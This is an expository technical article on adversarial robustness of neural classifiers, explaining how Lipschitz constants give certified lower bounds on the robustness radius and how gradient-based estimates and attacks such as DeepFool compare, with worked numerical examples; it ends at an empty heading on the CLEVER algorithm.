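# Certified Lower Bounds and Estimates of a Classifier's Robustness Radius from Lipschitz Constants

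## The robustness radius and three ways to put a number on it

A classifier assigns an input, such as an image, to one of a fixed set of classes. Neural networks do this well on ordinary inputs, but many change their answer when someone alters the input very slightly in a carefully chosen direction. The robustness radius at an input is the size of the smallest change that alters the classifier's decision. Computing it exactly is infeasible for most networks of practical size, so researchers estimate it or compute a guaranteed minimum instead. Both methods use the classifier's margin, which is the score of the chosen class minus that of the runner-up. The estimate divides this margin by its steepness at the input. The guaranteed minimum divides it by a Lipschitz constant, which is a proven upper limit on its steepness.

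Hein and Andriushchenko (2017) recall in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* that deliberate manipulation of classifiers first became a research problem in spam filtering, where spammers rewrote their messages until the filter let them through. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found a similar weakness in deep image classifiers and called the altered inputs "adversarial examples". One of their small networks classified handwritten digits with a test error of 1.64%. Perturbations averaging 0.058 per pixel, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, reduced its accuracy on the training images to zero. Larger random noise, with a standard deviation of 0.1, gave an error rate of 0% on the same images. The effect of a change therefore depends heavily on its direction, and the robustness radius concerns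 the worst direction.

Adversarial examples remain a problem. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) includes a standard network that correctly classifies 94.78% of ordinary test images but 0% when an attacker can change each colour value by up to 8/255.

### Scores, gaps and norms

A neural network classifier computes one score for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. These raw scores are the logits. A last step, the softmax, usually turns them into positive numbers that add up to one, but it keeps their order, so one can study the decision on the raw scores alone. Write f_c for the score of the predicted class and f_j for the score of some rival. The logit gap is

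g(x) = f_c(x) − f_j(x).

The gap between the predicted class's score and a rival's stays positive as long as the predicted class scores higher. With many classes, there is one gap per rival, and the decision changes at the point nearest the input where any gap reaches zero.

A large gap alone does not show that the robustness radius is large, because multiplying every score by 100 makes every gap 100 times larger without changing any decision. *LiST* (Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about temperature scaling, a common correction of a network's confidence that divides all its logits by one constant. This divides the gap and its steepness by the same factor, so their ratio, which does carry information about distance, stays the same.

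A norm turns the perturbation δ, the list of amounts added to the input's coordinates, into a single size, and a robustness radius means little unless one knows which norm was used. The 2-norm is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squares. The infinity-norm is the largest change to any one coordinate. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, consists of 3,072 numbers. Salvatore and colleagues use the usual infinity-norm budget for these images, 8/255, or about 0.031 per number. A perturbation that changes every number by that amount has a 2-norm of about 1.74.

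### Gradients and Lipschitz constants

The gradient of g is the list of its slopes, one for each coordinate. How fast g can fall per unit of perturbation depends on both the gradient and the norm used to measure the perturbation. Suppose the gradient is (3, 4). An attacker with a 2-norm budget lowers g fastest by moving straight against the gradient, and g falls by 5 per unit, which is the gradient's 2-norm. An attacker with an infinity-norm budget can move both coordinates by the full amount at once, so g falls by 3 + 4 = 7 per unit, which is the gradient's 1-norm, the sum of the absolute slopes.

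The dual norm measures the size of the gradient. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks* (Jordan and Dimakis, 2020) defines it as the largest dot product the gradient can have with a perturbation of size at most one. If the p-norm measures perturbations, the q-norm measures gradients, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The 2-norm is its own dual, and the infinity-norm pairs with the 1-norm.

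A gradient describes one point, whereas a Lipschitz constant covers a whole region. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, define it as the smallest L for which the change in output never exceeds L times the change in input. For a gap this reads

|g(x) − g(y)| ≤ L ‖x − y‖.

The constant is global if the inequality has to hold for all pairs of inputs. It is local if x and y range only over some neighbourhood, typically a ball around one input. A local constant is never larger than the global one. Hein and Andriushchenko call the constant a cross-Lipschitz constant when the function is a difference between two class scores, as g is.

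For a differentiable function g, the Lipschitz constant on a ball equals the largest dual norm of the gradient anywhere in that ball. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) builds its analysis on this fact. The change in g between any two points of the ball is the sum of the small changes along the straight line joining them, and each of these is at most the largest dual norm times the length of the step. So that dual norm is a valid L. No smaller L works, because a very short step in the worst direction, taken where the gradient's dual norm is largest, changes g by almost that much per unit of distance. The argument requires the line to stay inside the region, so *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) states the equality for convex regions, which include balls.

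Most networks are not differentiable everywhere because they are usually built from ReLUs, units that output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise, which put kinks in the function. By Rademacher's theorem, which Scaman and Virmaux rely on, a Lipschitz function still has a gradient at all points except a set of zero volume. Jordan and Dimakis proved the equality for Lipschitz functions in general by assigning to each kink the limits of the nearby gradients and all weighted averages of those limits. Software, however, can return a wrong gradient at a kink. Jordan and Dimakis show that the machine-learning library PyTorch returns a slope of 2 at zero for the formula 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which equals x and so has slope 1 everywhere.

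### The radius and the numbers around it

Hein and Andriushchenko formulate the robustness radius as the minimum of ‖δ‖ over all perturbations δ for which some other class scores at least as high as the original class at x + δ. One can also require x + δ to be a valid image, with every value between 0 and 1. Because this only removes perturbations, it cannot lower the minimum, so a radius proved without the condition remains valid with it. Weng and colleagues call the robustness radius the minimum adversarial distortion, while Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, call it the robustness of the classifier at a point.

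The minimisation is non-convex, and no efficient general method for it is known. Katz and colleagues showed that, for ReLU networks, even deciding whether a perturbation of a given size can change the decision is NP-complete (cited in Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026, *Lipschitz Thinking*). A program that decides this could find the radius by repeatedly halving an interval, but each answer may take time that grows exponentially with the size of the network.

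An attack searches for a perturbation that flips the decision, and the size of any it finds is an upper bound on the radius. If it finds one of size 0.9, the radius cannot be more than 0.9. How close this bound is to the radius depends on how good the search is. On one small CIFAR-10 network, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured the average perturbation each attack needed, as a fraction of the image's length. Their own method, DeepFool, gave 0.030, and the method of Szegedy and colleagues gave 0.039. The fast gradient sign method, which needs much less computation and takes a single step of the same size for every image, gave 0.13. Anyone who used only this last method would have overestimated the network's average robustness by a factor of at least four.

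A certificate gives a number from below: it is a radius that someone has proved to be no larger than the robustness radius. Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, name formal verification, randomised smoothing and Lipschitz bounds as the main ways to get one, though the guarantees from smoothing hold only with a chosen probability. The Lipschitz route divides the gap by a guaranteed upper bound on its Lipschitz constant. Certificates can be true and nearly worthless, since zero is always a valid one. The order is

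certificate ≤ robustness radius ≤ attack distance.

As Chiron and colleagues explain, the same bracket holds for a whole test set. The robust accuracy at size ε is the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly and whose radius is at least ε. It is at least the certified robust accuracy, which counts only the inputs with a certificate of at least ε, and at most the share of inputs on which the attacks failed.

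An estimate can fall anywhere in this order. The simplest is the first-order estimate, the gap g divided by the dual norm of its gradient at the input. If g is linear, the gradient is the same everywhere and the estimate is exact, as both Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues and Hein and Andriushchenko show. With the gradient (3, 4) from above and a gap of 1, the radius is 1/5 in the 2-norm and 1/7 in the infinity-norm. If g is nonlinear, the gradient at the input may differ from the gradients between the input and the decision boundary. Sampling gradients at many nearby points gives more information, but the result is still an estimate of a bound rather than a bound, as Goodfellow (2018) points out in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*.

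### An example with one coordinate

A made-up classifier illustrates these quantities. It has two classes, and its gap g depends only on the input coordinate x1. At the input of interest, x1 = 0 and g = 1. As x1 grows, g falls along three straight line segments.

| Range of x1 | Slope at which g falls | Value of g at the end of the range |
|---|---|---|
| up to 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 0.4 to 2 | 4 | −5.6 |
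| beyond 2 | 10 | no end |

At x1 = 0.4 the gap is still 0.8. It then falls at slope 4 and reaches zero after another 0.8/4 = 0.2, so the decision changes at x1 = 0.6. Moving x1 the other way only raises g, and changing the other coordinates has no effect on it. The robustness radius is therefore 0.6, and it is the same in every p-norm because the smallest perturbation that changes the decision changes only one coordinate.

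The gradient at the input has a single non-zero entry, of size 0.5, so its dual norm is 0.5 whichever norm is used. The first-order estimate is the gap divided by this dual norm, 1/0.5 = 2.0, which is more than three times the true radius. At x1 = 0.9, g = −1.2, so an attack that tested this value would give an attack distance of 0.9. That is also too high, but it comes with a perturbation that changes the predicted class.

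The Lipschitz constant of g on a ball around the input depends on the ball's radius. It is 0.5 for radii up to 0.4, 4 for radii above 0.4 and up to 2, and 10 for larger radii. The global constant is also 10, although the slope of 10 begins far beyond the point where the decision changes.

The first-order estimate can also be too small for the same function. At x1 = 2.5, the classifier predicts the other class with a gap of 10.6 and a slope of 10, so the estimate is 10.6/10 = 1.06. The decision boundary is still at 0.6, so the true radius is 2.5 − 0.6 = 1.9.

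None of these calculations used the correct label, so the radius of 0.6 holds whether the prediction at x1 = 0 is right or wrong. Brau and colleagues point out that if a model is confidently wrong at an input, a certificate guarantees only that it remains wrong throughout a neighbourhood. Chiron and colleagues and Massena and colleagues include correctness in their definitions by measuring the distance to the nearest input that does not receive the true label, which gives a misclassified input a radius of zero. Either way, a large radius does not prove that a classifier is good. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, observe that if extreme robustness is required, the best solution is a constant function, which gives every input the same label, so no perturbation can change its decision. This is why robust accuracy counts only inputs that are both stable and correctly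 classified.

In the example, we can read the radius off the table. For a real network, we have the gap and the gradient at the input, the gradients at as many other points as we have the compute to sample, and any upper limit on steepness that we can prove from the network's weights. To understand how much we can learn about the radius from each of these, we need to know when and why an estimate exceeds the true radius, why a proven bound is so often well below it, and how much closer the estimate and the bound can get if we train or build the network differently.

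## The theorem that turns a Lipschitz bound into a guaranteed radius

Suppose the predicted class's score exceeds its only rival's by 1, and this gap cannot shrink by more than 4 per unit of distance from the input. Then no perturbation smaller than 1/4 can close the gap. Hein and Andriushchenko proved a theorem that extends this reasoning to any number of classes and requires a Lipschitz bound only near the input.

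Their theorem concerns a classifier whose scores have gradients that exist everywhere and change continuously. Let c be the class it predicts at x, and let g_j = f_c − f_j be the gap to a rival class j. Draw a ball of radius R around x, measured in the p-norm, and let L_j(R) be the gap's local cross-Lipschitz constant there, which is the largest dual norm (q-norm) that the gradient of g_j reaches anywhere in the ball. The theorem states that the predicted class stays the same under every perturbation smaller than

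α = max_R min { R, min_j g_j(x) / L_j(R) }.

The maximum is over all positive radii R, and the inner minimum is over all rival classes j. Hein and Andriushchenko also include perturbations of size exactly α. Two classes can tie at that size, so Luo and colleagues use a strict inequality.

### The proof, step by step

Assume that some perturbation δ makes class j score at least as high as c. The gap g_j is then positive at x and zero or negative at x + δ. Follow the straight line between these two points, with t running from 0 to 1. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the total change in the gap is the integral of its rate of change along the line:

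g_j(x + δ) − g_j(x) = ∫₀¹ ⟨∇g_j(x + tδ), δ⟩ dt.

The angle brackets stand for the dot product. Since the gap has to fall from g_j(x) to zero or below, the integral must be −g_j(x) or less.

Hölder's inequality limits how negative it can be. The absolute value of a dot product is never larger than the q-norm of one vector times the p-norm of the other, so

g_j(x) ≤ ‖δ‖_p ∫₀¹ ‖∇g_j(x + tδ)‖_q dt.

The remaining integral is the average steepness of the gap along the path, so δ must be at least as large as the gap divided by this average. Nobody can evaluate this lower bound without knowing δ, because the path depends on δ. Hein and Andriushchenko therefore replace the average with L_j(R), the maximum steepness over the whole ball. The average along a path inside the ball cannot exceed this maximum.

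This replacement works only if δ has size at most R, so that the path stays inside the ball. A longer path may cross steeper regions outside. The guarantee is therefore the smaller of the radius R and the ratio g_j(x)/L_j(R). Without the cap at R, the guarantee can be false. In the one-coordinate example, the steepest slope within 0.4 of the input is 0.5, and dividing the gap of 1 by this slope gives 2.0, but the decision changes at 0.6.

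With several rivals, the one with the smallest ratio determines the guarantee, and it may not be the runner-up. For example, if the runner-up trails by 1 and its gap has steepness 0.5, its ratio is 2, but a class that trails by 1.5 with a gap of steepness 3 has a ratio of 0.5 and so determines the guarantee instead.

The argument holds for every R, so one may choose the R that gives the largest guarantee. A small R caps the guarantee at a low value, while a large ball may contain steep regions that reduce the ratio. If only valid images count, Hein and Andriushchenko note that one can take the maximum over only the valid part of the ball. The line segment between two valid images contains only valid images, so the proof still holds, and the smaller region may lower L_j(R) and cannot raise it.

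### Extending the theorem to ReLU networks

The theorem as stated does not cover ReLU networks, because their gaps have kinks. Weng and colleagues removed this restriction. They began with a shorter proof that uses the Lipschitz inequality directly. If the constant of g_j is L, then

g_j(x + δ) ≥ g_j(x) − L‖δ‖_p,

and the right-hand side stays positive as long as ‖δ‖_p is less than g_j(x)/L. They illustrate it with a double cone. In one dimension, the graph of the gap lies between two straight lines that cross at the input and have slopes L and −L. The gap cannot reach zero before the falling line does. This proof uses no gradients at all, so the only question left is how to obtain L for a function with kinks.

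Their answer is the one-sided directional derivative,

D⁺h(x; d) = lim (h(x + td) − h(x)) / t, as t falls to zero from above.

It is the slope of h just after leaving x in the direction d. For a single ReLU at zero, this slope is 1 to the right and 0 to the left, although the ordinary derivative does not exist there. Weng and colleagues take L from the largest such slope over all points of a convex region and all directions of p-norm 1.

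The proof that this L is valid uses the straight line between two points of the region. Each ReLU is either on or off, so there are finitely many on-off combinations, and the line passes through finitely many kinks. Between consecutive kinks, the function is differentiable along the line, and by the mean value theorem it changes by at most L times the length of that piece. Adding up these changes gives the Lipschitz inequality for the two end points. The guarantee and its local version therefore hold unchanged for ReLU networks.

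In practice, one would like to use the gradients that software computes with the chain rule, but these can be wrong at a kink. Jordan and Dimakis proved that for a ReLU network "in general position", the chain rule always returns a limit of nearby gradients or a weighted average of such limits. A network is in general position if its kinks intersect only as randomly placed surfaces would. The networks that are not in general position have zero volume in the space of all possible weights.

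### Three certificates for the same input

The one-coordinate classifier needs the extended theorem, because the slope of its gap jumps from 0.5 to 4 at x1 = 0.4 and to 10 at x1 = 2. The gap at the input is 1. The table shows the theorem applied with different balls.

| Radius R of the ball | Largest slope in the ball | Gap divided by slope | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
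| 0.4 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| unlimited | 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The best choice is R = 0.4, which certifies a radius of 0.4. Fixing R at 1 gives 0.25, and the global constant gives 0.1. All three are correct lower bounds on the true radius of 0.6.

The global certificate is the smallest because it uses the slope of 10 from far beyond the decision boundary. With R = 1, the calculation excludes that slope but treats the gap as if it fell at a rate of 4 from the start, although it falls at only 0.5 over the first 0.4. With R = 0.4, the slope is right, and the cap limits the result. The gap is still 0.8 at the edge of the ball, but any larger ball includes the slope of 4, which the theorem would then apply to the whole path.

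All of the loss therefore comes from using the maximum steepness instead of the average. On the way to x1 = 0.6, the average steepness is (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 4)/0.6, or about 1.67. Dividing the gap by this average gives exactly 0.6.

Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh (2018), in *RecurJac*, recover some of this loss with a sequence of growing balls. A point at distance t from the input lies in the ball of radius t, so the steepness at that point is at most L(t), the constant of that ball. The gap can therefore fall by no more than the integral of L(t) from 0 to r, and r is certified if this integral is less than the gap. In the example, the integral is 0.2 + 4(r − 0.4) for r between 0.4 and 2. It reaches the gap of 1 at r = 0.6, the true radius, so this method certifies every smaller radius. For real networks, Zhang and colleagues overestimate the integral slightly by dividing the distance into 30 intervals,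 which requires bounding the constant for 30 balls instead of one.

The method is exact here because the steepest part of each ball lies on the attacker's path. If the gap rose at slope 4 as x1 dropped below −0.1, the robustness radius would stay the same, since a rising gap cannot change the decision. But every ball of radius above 0.1 would have a constant of at least 4, and the integral would reach 1 at a radius of 0.3375. The ordinary theorem would give 0.25 at best. A Lipschitz constant limits the size of a change regardless of direction, so steep rises reduce the certificate as much as steep falls do.

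### One constant for the whole network

The theorem needs a constant for each gap. Many methods give a single constant for the network as a whole, which limits how far the vector of all its scores can move. If the network's 2-norm constant is L, then a perturbation of size ‖δ‖₂ moves the score vector by at most L‖δ‖₂. Tsuzuku and colleagues proved that the prediction is safe if

‖δ‖₂ < gap / (√2 L),

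where the gap is the one to the runner-up.

The factor √2 arises because a movement of the scores can lower the predicted class's score and raise a rival's at the same time. If the predicted score falls by a and the rival's rises by b, the gap closes by a + b, while the length of the movement is at least √(a² + b²). A movement of length 1 that changes only the predicted score closes the gap by 1. If the two scores share the movement equally, each changes by about 0.71 and the gap closes by about 1.41, which is the maximum. The bound still holds if a different rival takes the lead along the way, because the highest rival score cannot rise by more than the largest rise of any single rival. No smaller factor works for every network, because in a network with two outputs h and −h, any change moves the scores by equal and opposite amounts, which requires the full √2.

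Luo and colleagues derive the factor for other norms. The gap is the dot product of the score vector with a vector that has 1 in the position of the predicted class, −1 in the position of the rival and 0 elsewhere. By Hölder's inequality, the gap's Lipschitz constant is at most L times the q-norm of that vector, which is 2^(1/q). Brau and colleagues state the certificate in the same general form, with the gap divided by 2^(1/q) L. The factor is √2 for the 2-norm. It is 2 for the infinity-norm, where q is 1, because both scores can change by the full amount. It is 1 for the 1-norm, because the sizes of the score changes can add up to no more than a fixed total. In each case, L is defined using the p-norm for both input and output.

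The certificate can also use a separate Lipschitz constant for each score. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021) start with this version in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*. If K_c and K_j are Lipschitz constants for the two scores, then K_c + K_j is one for the gap between them. They then give a tighter variant with a constant for the gap itself. Hein and Andriushchenko make the same comparison and point out that small constants for the scores imply a small constant for the gap, but not the reverse.

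These formulas can certify very different radii. Take two linear scores, f_c = 10x1 + x2 and f_j = 10x1 − x2, at the input (0, 0.5). The gap between them is 2x2, which is 1 at this input, and the true radius in the 2-norm is 0.5. Moving x1 by one unit raises both scores by 10, which moves the score vector by √200 without changing the gap. The whole-network formula therefore divides the gap by √2 × √200 = 20 and certifies a radius of only 0.05. The separate constants are about 10.05 each, and dividing by their sum gives nearly the same radius. The gap itself has Lipschitz constant 2, which certifies the full radius of 0.5.

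Tsuzuku and colleagues recover part of this advantage cheaply when the last layer is fully connected, so that each score is a weighted sum of the outputs of the layers before it. Let w_c and w_j be the weights for the two classes, and let L_sub be a constant for the network without its last layer. The gap depends on those earlier outputs only through the difference w_c − w_j, so its constant is at most L_sub ‖w_c − w_j‖₂. The certificate is the smallest value, over all rivals, of

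(f_c(x) − f_j(x)) / (L_sub ‖w_c − w_j‖₂).

Anything the last layer adds equally to both scores cancels. If the two linear scores above came from a one-layer network, L_sub would be 1, the weight difference would be (0, 2), and the certificate would be exact. The formula is never worse than the √2 version when that version's L is the product of L_sub and the last layer's own constant. It still doesn't take advantage of cancellation in earlier layers, because L_sub bounds how far their outputs can move in any direction. Tsuzuku and colleagues used this sharper formula in all their experiments.

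### Where the bound is exact

For a linear classifier, the certificate equals the robustness radius, as the first-order estimate does. If the score of class j is ⟨w_j, x⟩, then L_j(R) is ‖w_c − w_j‖_q for every R. One can make the ball large enough that the cap no longer matters, and the theorem gives

α = min_j ⟨w_c − w_j, x⟩ / ‖w_c − w_j‖_q.

A perturbation of this size that closes the gap shows that no larger radius is possible. The earlier example, with a gap of 1 and gradient (3, 4), has such a perturbation in each norm. In the 2-norm, the perturbation (−0.12, −0.16) has length 0.2 and changes the gap by −0.36 − 0.64 = −1. In the infinity-norm, lowering both coordinates by 1/7 changes the gap by −3/7 − 4/7 = −1. Replacing the average and applying Hölder's inequality lose nothing here, because the steepness is constant and the attacker can move in the worst direction throughout.

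Brau and colleagues describe nonlinear two-class classifiers whose score equals the distance to the decision boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. The gradient of such a score has length 1 almost everywhere, so the certificate is again the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the decision.

### Local or global constants

Hein and Andriushchenko argue for local Lipschitz constants by describing an ideal robust classifier. Its scores would be nearly constant within each class and change sharply between classes. The sharp transitions alone would determine the global constant, even when it is applied to inputs far from them.

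Suppose the gap stays at 1 up to a distance of 4.95 from the input, then falls at slope 20 and reaches zero at 5. The global constant certifies a radius of 1/20 = 0.05, one hundredth of the true radius. The local version certifies 4.95, because the gap is constant within a ball of that radius.

In experiments on networks with one hidden layer, Hein and Andriushchenko found that their local bounds were up to 8 times smaller than the global bounds that follow from the method of Szegedy and colleagues. Working locally accounts for part of the difference. The global bounds were also looser because they added up bounds for two separate scores, while the local ones bounded the gap directly.

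Leino and colleagues reply that sharp transitions are unnecessary. They prove that if local constants certify every input in a finite set at some radius ε, then another classifier exists that gives these inputs the same labels and certifies them all at ε with its global constant. They first show that two inputs in the set with different labels must be more than 2ε apart. Otherwise their midpoint would lie within ε of both and would have to be given both labels.

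The new classifier then gives every point the label of the nearest input in the set. Its decision boundary runs halfway between differently labelled neighbours, so it stays more than ε away from every input in the set. The score is the distance to this boundary divided by ε, with the sign showing the class. This score never changes faster than 1/ε per unit of distance, and its absolute value is above 1 at every input in the set, which is enough for a global certificate of ε. In the example with the sharp transition, if the nearest input of the other class is at distance 10, a gap that falls steadily from 5 to −5 over that distance has the same boundary, and its global constant of 1 certifies the full radius of 5.

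This answers the objection for someone who can choose the classifier, but it does not make an existing network's global constant smaller. For a given network, the exact local constant always gives a certificate at least as large, with a well-chosen R. The proof also does not guarantee accuracy on inputs outside the set, where copying the nearest neighbour's label may work poorly. Leino and colleagues add that training may not find such a classifier and that a computed bound on its global constant may be too loose to use. Their practical argument for global constants is that they require less computation, since one global constant serves every input, while a local constant must be calculated for each.

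### The denominator must be an upper bound

In every version of the theorem, the number in the denominator must be at least as large as the true Lipschitz constant of the gap over the region in question. Overestimating the constant makes the certified radius smaller, but it is still valid. The proof fails if the number is too small, because one step replaces the average along the path with the maximum over the ball, and the average may exceed the number used for that maximum.

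Using the wrong norm is one way to make this mistake. In the linear example with gradient (3, 4), dividing by the 2-norm constant of 5 instead of 7 gives an infinity-norm radius of 0.2, but the true radius is about 0.14.

Sampling is a more common source of underestimates. Zhang and colleagues note that constants from sampled points are usually too low, and Tsuzuku and colleagues exclude approximated local constants from certification for this reason. In the one-coordinate example, suppose the constant for R = 1 is the steepest slope found at ten random points between −1 and 1. The slope is 4 on 30% of this interval, so the chance that all ten points miss it is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. More points would lower this chance but not to zero. If all the points miss it, the denominator is 0.5, the ratio is 2.0, and the cap reduces the supposed certificate to 1, well above the true radius of 0.6.

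An underestimate of the Lipschitz constant can still give a safe radius. The true radius in this example is 0.6. Dividing by 3 instead of 4 gives 0.33, which is safe, while dividing by 1.5 gives 0.67, which is too large. We can't make this comparison for a real network because we don't know its true radius. So unless we have proved that the denominator is at least the Lipschitz constant, the result is only an estimate, even if it happens to be safe.

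## Estimates from gradients: one point or many samples

Proving an upper bound on a Lipschitz constant is harder than computing the gradient at an input, which takes one backward pass. Several methods therefore estimate the robustness radius from gradients alone. Some use only the gradient at the input, while others sample gradients at many points in a ball around it to estimate the maximum gradient norm in that ball.

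### The first-order estimate

A small perturbation δ changes a smooth gap g by roughly the dot product of δ with the gradient. This is the first-order Taylor expansion:

g(x + δ) ≈ g(x) + ⟨∇g(x), δ⟩.

The first-order estimate is the size of the smallest δ that makes the right-hand side zero. Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification*, derive it for every p-norm. The linear approximation has to fall by g(x). By the definition of the dual norm, a perturbation of size ‖δ‖_p can lower it by at most ‖δ‖_p ‖∇g(x)‖_q, so

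‖δ‖_p ≥ g(x) / ‖∇g(x)‖_q.

Equality holds if the perturbation goes in the direction that lowers the approximation fastest. In the 1-norm, moving only the coordinate with the steepest slope achieves this, so the estimate for the earlier example, with a gap of 1 and a gradient of (3, 4), is 1/4. With several rival classes, the estimate is the smallest ratio, as in the theorem.

The approximation ignores how the gradient changes between x and the perturbed point. Suppose the gradient changes by at most M per unit of distance, measured in the 2-norm, and let G be its length at x. After a perturbation of length r, the gap is at least g(x) − Gr − Mr²/2, so every r that keeps this expression positive is a certified radius. A bound on the curvature therefore gives a guarantee, though usually for a smaller radius than the first-order estimate. With g(x) = 1, G = 1 and M = 4, the first-order estimate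 is 1, but the bound certifies only radii below 0.5.

ReLU networks have no such M because they are piecewise linear, and their gradients jump where the pieces meet. For two classes, the estimate is exact if the ball of that radius around the input lies within the input's linear piece. In the one-coordinate example, the piece ends at 0.4 but the estimate is 2.0, so the formula applies a slope of 0.5 far beyond where it is correct.

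### DeepFool: repeating the estimate

The DeepFool attack by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues repeats this calculation. At each step, it replaces every gap with its linear approximation at the current point, finds the rival with the smallest ratio and moves to the point where that rival's approximation reaches zero. The length of the first step is the first-order estimate at the input. The attack stops when the predicted class changes. The steps often converge to the boundary without crossing it, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues multiply the final perturbation by 1.02.

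In the one-coordinate example, an attack that starts at x1 = 2.5 first moves a distance of 1.06, to x1 = 1.44. The classifier still predicts the same class there, with a gap of 3.36 and a slope of 4. The second step is therefore 3.36/4 = 0.84 and ends at the boundary, x1 = 0.6. The two steps total 1.90, which is the true radius, although the first-order estimate was only 1.06.

DeepFool does worse when it starts at x1 = 0. Its first step lands at x1 = 2.0, where the class has already changed, so the attack stops far beyond the true radius of 0.6. The result is still a valid attack distance, unlike the first-order estimate alone.

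Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues say that DeepFool is greedy and need not find the smallest perturbation. For two classes, it is a form of Newton's method for finding any zero of a function. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, point out that the method has no bias towards the original input, so it typically goes further than necessary. Their attack also uses linear approximations but adds such a bias.

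Even so, DeepFool's advantage over the fast gradient sign method can be much larger than the factor of about four on the small CIFAR-10 network. On GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, DeepFool's average perturbation was 0.0019 of the image's norm, while the fast gradient sign method's was 0.047, about 25 times as large.

### Training with the estimate

Elsayed and colleagues use the first-order estimate as a training target. For an image of class y and a rival class i, their loss is

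max{0, γ + (f_i(x) − f_y(x)) / ‖∇f_i(x) − ∇f_y(x)‖_q}.

If the network classifies the image correctly, the fraction is the negative of the estimated distance to the boundary, and the loss is zero when that distance is at least the chosen margin γ. If the network ranks the rival class higher, the fraction is positive, and the loss is γ plus the estimated distance back to the boundary. The same formula applies to hidden layers, with the layer's output in place of x.

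The exact derivative of this loss would require second derivatives of the network. To avoid them, Elsayed and colleagues recompute the gradient norm at every training step but treat it as a constant when they update the weights. They therefore update the weights to widen the gap, without directly aiming to make the function flatter. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, this simplification made little difference to accuracy.

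On CIFAR-10, the average first-order estimate for test images was about 100 after large-margin training and about 70 after ordinary training. This is weak evidence of robustness, because the loss rewards a high estimate even if the true radius does not grow. Attacks are a more independent test. On ImageNet, where both kinds of training gave an accuracy of about 78%, a fast gradient sign attack of size 0.1 reduced accuracy to 33% for the ordinary network and 44% for the large-margin network. A stronger attack could still find smaller perturbations that cause errors.

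### When the gradient's direction gives a provable error

Brau, Rossolini and colleagues (2022), in *On the Minimal Adversarial Perturbation for Deep Neural Networks*, use the gradient only to choose a direction. They then search along a straight line in that direction for the first point where the actual gap is zero, at distance t from the input. In the one-coordinate example, starting at x1 = 0, this gives the true radius, t = 0.6, whereas DeepFool gave 2.0. In higher dimensions the line may miss the nearest part of the boundary, so in general t is an attack distance and can exceed the true radius.

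Near the boundary, they can limit how much too large it is. They prove for a two-class classifier that there is a distance σ such that every input with a robustness radius r below σ satisfies

r ≤ t ≤ ρr,

where ρ is a chosen factor between √2 and 2, and σ depends on this choice. Two facts about smooth functions lead to this result. Close to the boundary, the gradient at the input points in almost the same direction as the gradient at the nearest boundary point. A small piece of the boundary is also nearly flat, so it fits between two parallel planes that are close together. A line along the gradient must then cross the boundary soon after it would have crossed a flat one.

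This certifies that the radius is at least the smaller of σ and t/ρ, so σ caps the bound, much as R does in the Lipschitz theorem.

The proof requires a smooth gap whose gradient is never zero on the boundary, and a boundary that stays within a bounded region. Brau, Rossolini and colleagues derive a lower limit for σ, which for ρ ≈ 1.46 is about 0.135 times the smallest gradient length near the boundary divided by the largest curvature there. A linear classifier has no curvature, so σ has no limit. A ReLU network is not smooth, so they treat it as a close approximation of some smooth function. Rounding off a kink over a width w changes the slope within that width, so the curvature is proportional to 1/w, and the guaranteed σ shrinks as the smooth function gets closer to the network.

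They could not calculate σ for deep networks, so they estimated it from test images. They treated distances from a slower, more thorough attack as the true radii, compared t with them, and took the smallest distance at which the ratio exceeded ρ. For ρ ≈ 1.46, the estimates of σ were 0.59 on MNIST, 0.58 on traffic signs, 0.13 on CIFAR-10 and 0.08 on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images. The average distance to the boundary on CIFAR-10 was 0.49, so the estimated range covered only inputs unusually close to the boundary.

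They then tried to find adversarial examples smaller than t/ρ for images within these ranges. None of the four attacks succeeded on MNIST or the traffic signs, but on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 they succeeded on one image each. Those two ranges were estimates and were evidently too wide, so these results do not contradict the theorem. The search along the line can also introduce errors. With Newton's method instead of repeated halving, the estimated range on CIFAR-10 shrank from 0.13 to 0.01, probably because Newton's method does not always find the first crossing.

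### Sampling slopes between pairs of points

The other approach estimates the local Lipschitz constant itself from many points. Wood and Zhang did this in 1996 for functions of one variable. According to Weng and colleagues, Wood and Zhang's method measures the slope between pairs of sampled points, |g(x) − g(y)| / ‖x − y‖, and applies extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, to estimate the largest possible slope.

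With one variable, the line between any two points runs along the gradient, but with thousands of variables, the line between two random points is usually almost at right angles to it. For a linear function of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image, the typical slope in a random direction is about 1/√3072, or 1.8%, of the gradient's length. The method therefore tends to underestimate the Lipschitz constant and overestimate the radius. Weng and colleagues tested it on a small convolutional CIFAR-10 network with randomly chosen target classes. The average estimated radius was 2.50, while an attack changed the decision with perturbations averaging 0.37.

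### The CLEVER algorithm

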